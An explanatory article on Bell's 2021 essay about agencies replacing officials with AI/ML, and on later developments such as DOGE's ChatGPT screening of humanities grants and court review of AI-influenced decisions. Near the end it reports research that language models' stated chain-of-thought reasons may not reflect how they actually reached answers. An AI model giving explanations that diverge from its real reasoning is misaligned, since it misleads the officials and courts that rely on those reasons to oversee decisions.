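Bell does not explain in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021) why he took up the subject, and no later statement by him on AI has turned up. Tushnet probably invited him, as guest editors usually do. Bell's own reasons can only be inferred from the essay. He drew many of his examples from "Government by Algorithm" (2020), a report on agencies' use of AI that ACUS had commissioned from David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho, Catherine Sharkey and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He asked the same questions about those examples that he had been asking for twenty years, about how much discretion rules should leave to officials and whether the government can explain what it does. He also cited his 1999 article on legislative history for the point that courts claim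 to require some rational link between the trait a statute targets and the harm it should prevent.

### Shoes, fruit and screensavers

Programmers of older government software had to work out how the world behaved and write that into the code. Artificial intelligence and machine learning find associations in data that programmers may never have noticed. Bell imagines an algorithm that predicts people's taste in shoes from the fruit they buy for breakfast. Such an algorithm is opaque if its programmers cannot fully explain how it reached a result. It is also nonintuitive, because breakfast fruit has no obvious connection to taste in shoes. Bell calls this "a sort of empirical magic", which is why his title refers to sorcerers.

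The agencies in the ACUS report mostly used AI/ML to help people make decisions. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, software read companies' announcements of important events and picked out market changes that might deserve investigation. If an official agreed, staff requested trading records from brokers, and another algorithm searched them for signs of insider trading. The Social Security Administration estimated which disability claims were likely to succeed and moved those to the front of the line, but a judge still decided each one. Its Insight software checked draft decisions for mistakes, such as citations to nonexistent regulations.

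Bell thinks AI/ML could go further because many agency decisions are really predictions. In the last step of the injured warehouse worker's disability claim, for example, the agency decides whether someone of her age, education and physical capacity could find enough suitable jobs. It uses a grid from 1978 that gives a yes or no for each combination. An algorithm could use many more factors.

Bell sees less use for AI/ML in answering moral questions, estimating the effects of a new policy, or resolving disputes about past events. If a computer's screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time, that percentage is a good basis for guessing its color tomorrow. But if a witness saw the screen at 9:33 last night, it would be odd to rely on the percentage to decide what color it was then.

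### Finer rules, new managers

Algorithms would appeal to agency heads mainly because they are consistent. Line officials may misunderstand a policy, apply it unevenly or resist it. Written rules reduce these problems but are crude. In 1960, the Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many healthy pilots and did nothing about younger ones at greater risk. Agencies can soften such rules by giving officials discretion, but this brings back the inconsistency. An algorithm that weighed many medical facts might avoid both problems.

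Managers would then have to decide whether the algorithm's output was binding. If it was, the agency would need fewer line officials, and those who stayed might lose status. Its leaders would instead depend on the data specialists who chose the training data and updated the algorithm, and might find these specialists even harder to supervise than line officials.

Officials who could override the output might bring back the uneven judgments the agency had wanted to eliminate. Bell cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq for evidence that overrides may not improve results. An official who doesn't know how much weight the algorithm gave to a medical report also can't tell whether that weight was right. This is one of Bell's best points, because people often propose human review as the remedy for an opaque algorithm. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling later gave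 "human in the loop", the usual name for such review, as an example of AI vocabulary that can mislead.

### The standard that nobody announced

Bell's main argument about adjudication comes from *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998), a Supreme Court case about the National Labor Relations Board. Under the board's announced standard, an employer had to have a "reasonable doubt" that most of its workers still supported their union. In practice, the board made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another, even if it does so consistently.

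Bell argues that an AI/ML algorithm does much the same thing. Suppose Social Security trained one on past disability decisions, and it learned to give weight to the region where a claimant lived. The agency would still tell the injured worker that her claim depended on her ability to work, but the decision would also depend on where she lived. Treating every claimant in the region alike would not fix this. The argument is strongest when the output decides the case or strongly influences the person who does, and much weaker when the software only sorts the waiting list.

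Judges would also struggle to review such decisions. They normally defer to agencies, and in a close case an agency could often support either result. Some scholars have suggested that courts examine how an agency built and tested its algorithm instead of checking individual outcomes. Bell sees the appeal but asks how judges without technical training would do it. He notes that courts faced a similar difficulty when Congress created agencies to regulate complex science and technology. Those courts responded by checking whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and allowed the public to take part.

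### Credit scores and truck drivers

An agency could try to solve the secrecy problem by publishing what its algorithm found. Bell imagines an algorithm that links long-haul truck drivers' accidents to their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The agency turns these factors into a grid and uses it to issue or withdraw licenses. The standard is now public, but Bell thinks the rule would probably fail in court.

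Bell begins by distinguishing correlation from cause. Another factor, more obviously related to dangerous driving, may explain the pattern, and many safe drivers would lose their jobs over facts that seem irrelevant. He expects courts to strike down the rule as arbitrary and capricious unless the agency can show why the factors matter. He would accept a surprising link if the agency could show it was causal.

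His next objection is that the government should reward or punish people for their conduct, not for accidents of birth. Drivers can improve their credit scores, but doing so would not make them better drivers. This objection is weaker on its own, since the pilots' rule also depended on something nobody could change, their age. But everyone can see why age matters to the risk of a heart attack, so the objection leads back to the question of cause.

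Bell also worries about the public comment process. Normally an agency has to explain its own rule, but if it could defend the grid by saying that it had built the algorithm properly, critics would have to prove that the correlation was a coincidence or find its real cause themselves.

He does see one advantage in algorithms. They can adjust to new data, whereas legislative rules are slow for agencies to revise. But he expects judges to be uneasy about changes that the public cannot see and had no chance to comment on.

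### Secrets in enforcement

Agencies have the most freedom when they choose whom to investigate. They cannot pursue every violation, and courts generally do not treat the cost of an unsuccessful investigation as a legal harm. Bell worries here about secret law. Companies cannot know what attracts an agency's attention if it hides the criteria its algorithm uses, but if it publishes them, companies may simply avoid the triggers, so the criteria replace the law the agency is trying to enforce. Wealthy companies would also be better able to understand a complicated algorithm.

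Disclosure is harder still when a private company owns the code. Bell thought FOIA probably let agencies withhold a contractor's proprietary algorithm, especially after the Supreme Court expanded the exemption for confidential business information in 2019. He added in a note that agencies had built most of the algorithms in the ACUS report themselves. They may no longer do so. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop about 63 percent of the AI uses for which agencies gave details, and 72 percent of those in full operation. However, most agency entries gave no details, and code that a contractor helped develop is not always secret.

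### The disagreement with Coglianese and Lehr

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had taken a more favorable view in a 2017 article, "Regulating by Robot". Coglianese was later a consultant with Bell on the ACUS disclosure project. Bell relies on the article for several points. He agrees with Coglianese and Lehr that AI/ML has a limited role in rulemaking, because agencies have to make value judgments and work out what effects a regulation would cause.

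Bell disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr in two endnotes. In note 54, which follows his statement that the agency would have to supply an intuitive or causal link to save the truck-driver rule, he says only that he disagrees with them on this point. Elsewhere in the essay, he supports his view by arguing that courts demand a closer connection between means and ends from agencies than from legislatures, citing a footnote in *State Farm*, the airbag case.

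Note 55 is about race and gender. Coglianese and Lehr thought an agency could overcome the legal problem by using a finely tuned algorithm that weighed many factors. Bell is "far more skeptical" and argues that the government could not constitutionally consider life expectancy tables that use race, however many other variables an algorithm added. The example is convincing for algorithms that take race as an input, though less helpful for the harder case of algorithms that are never given a person's race but produce similar results from other data.

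*Deconstruct?* (2021), from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, contrasted the two *Dædalus* essays. Bell warned of threats to the core values of administrative law, while Coglianese suggested that responsible use of algorithms could make decisions more accurate, provided that the automated state was also empathic. It is unclear how far scholars outside the journal have used Bell's essay.

### Agencies adopt language models

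Bell wrote mainly about algorithms that sort, score and predict. Since then, agencies have also adopted generative AI, including language models that write text. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports an official count of 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds at 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024. About half were in operation or on trial. Brookings counts 41 agencies and reports an increase of only 69 percent. Its percentages imply a higher 2024 total, about 2,100, which would explain the smaller increase.

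Bell had predicted that agencies would have to make AI/ML more transparent and intuitive before it made significant inroads. Agencies went ahead without first providing that transparency. Brookings counted 445 "high-impact" uses in 2025, and more than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The "high-impact" label covers only AI that is the "principal basis" for an outcome, while the Biden administration's rules also covered AI that significantly influenced one. An agency can therefore avoid the label by treating the output as advice, even if officials nearly always follow it. But many of the 3,611 uses are for routine office work, so the count is little evidence for or against Bell's narrower prediction that the law would hold back the most ambitious uses.

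Rulemaking is one of those uses. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal for deregulation. A contributor to Notice & Comment argued that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has abandoned its duty to deliberate and explain.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends that members of the public ask agencies directly whether they used AI. His organization, Governing for Impact, did so in a comment on a proposed regulation from the government's personnel office. The comment also asked what prompts staff had entered, what the AI had produced and how staff had checked it. Ascher argues that agencies already have to disclose the key facts behind a proposed regulation and explain the assumptions of their computer models. He concedes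 that these requirements may not cover every use of AI. Where they do, commenters would get some of the information that Bell feared they would lack.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon described how DOGE had chosen them. The endowment's staff had already marked the grants they thought involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the others. He asked whether each related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with an explanation under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret the term.

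ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. It also linked a project digitizing books with movable flaps to "inclusivity". The endowment's acting head, Michael McDonald, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He urged DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but DOGE refused.

McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also blocked the administration from carrying them out, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The plaintiffs had also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, but she did not list this among her grounds, so the ruling does not test Bell's prediction about that kind of review.

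The facts still resemble Bell's *Allentown Mack* problem, since nobody could say what standard ChatGPT had applied. But Bell worried about hidden patterns in data, and the cause here was that Fox had asked a vague question about projects whose applications he had not read. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, so ChatGPT's answers may have changed few outcomes.

Three months later, arbitrary-and-capricious review was central to *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). The department had changed the terms of its teen pregnancy prevention grants to require teaching on abstinence and "body literacy". Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continued, finding it likely arbitrary and capricious, partly because the department had not explained its criteria. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop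 Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), he noted that two of seven cited articles seemed to be invented and three were not in the journals named. He called such faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though that is not a finding that the department had used AI. Social Security's Insight software checked drafts written by people for much the same kind of mistake.

### Do written reasons answer Bell's objection?

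A language model can explain its answer in ordinary English, which the algorithms in Bell's essay generally could not. Social Security could also ask one to apply the agency's published regulations to the injured worker's file, instead of training an algorithm on past decisions. If the model did so faithfully, the *Allentown Mack* problem would disappear.

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping doubts that agencies can count on this. The post examines chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to set out its intermediate steps. Early studies found this improved accuracy on simple arithmetic and logic problems. Later ones found that models sometimes changed course at the last step, and that the technique could make invented facts harder to detect. Ping argues that a model's explanation has to match how it reached its answer, because courts generally reject reasons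 an agency supplies after the fact. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, and a plausible explanation can make this worse.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but even an accurate model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. In Bell's terms, the agency could still announce one standard and apply another.

Courts may not ask for that much. One contributor to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* argues that judges will look at whether evidence supports the final rule, and whether the rule answers significant comments and makes sense. If it does, they are unlikely to examine how the agency used AI unless something else makes them suspicious. Human officials' stated reasons can be incomplete too. On this view, a model's explanation could be acceptable if a responsible official checked it against the record and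 adopted it.

The humanities grants show that even poor explanations can be useful. McDonald and McMahon could see from ChatGPT's one-line explanations that some of the classifications made no sense, which they could not have seen from a score alone. But the explanations didn't protect anyone at the time, because DOGE made the final decisions and ignored McDonald's objections.

Written reasons would help least with the truck drivers. A language model could explain persuasively why people with low credit scores have more accidents, but the agency would still need evidence that the explanation was true.
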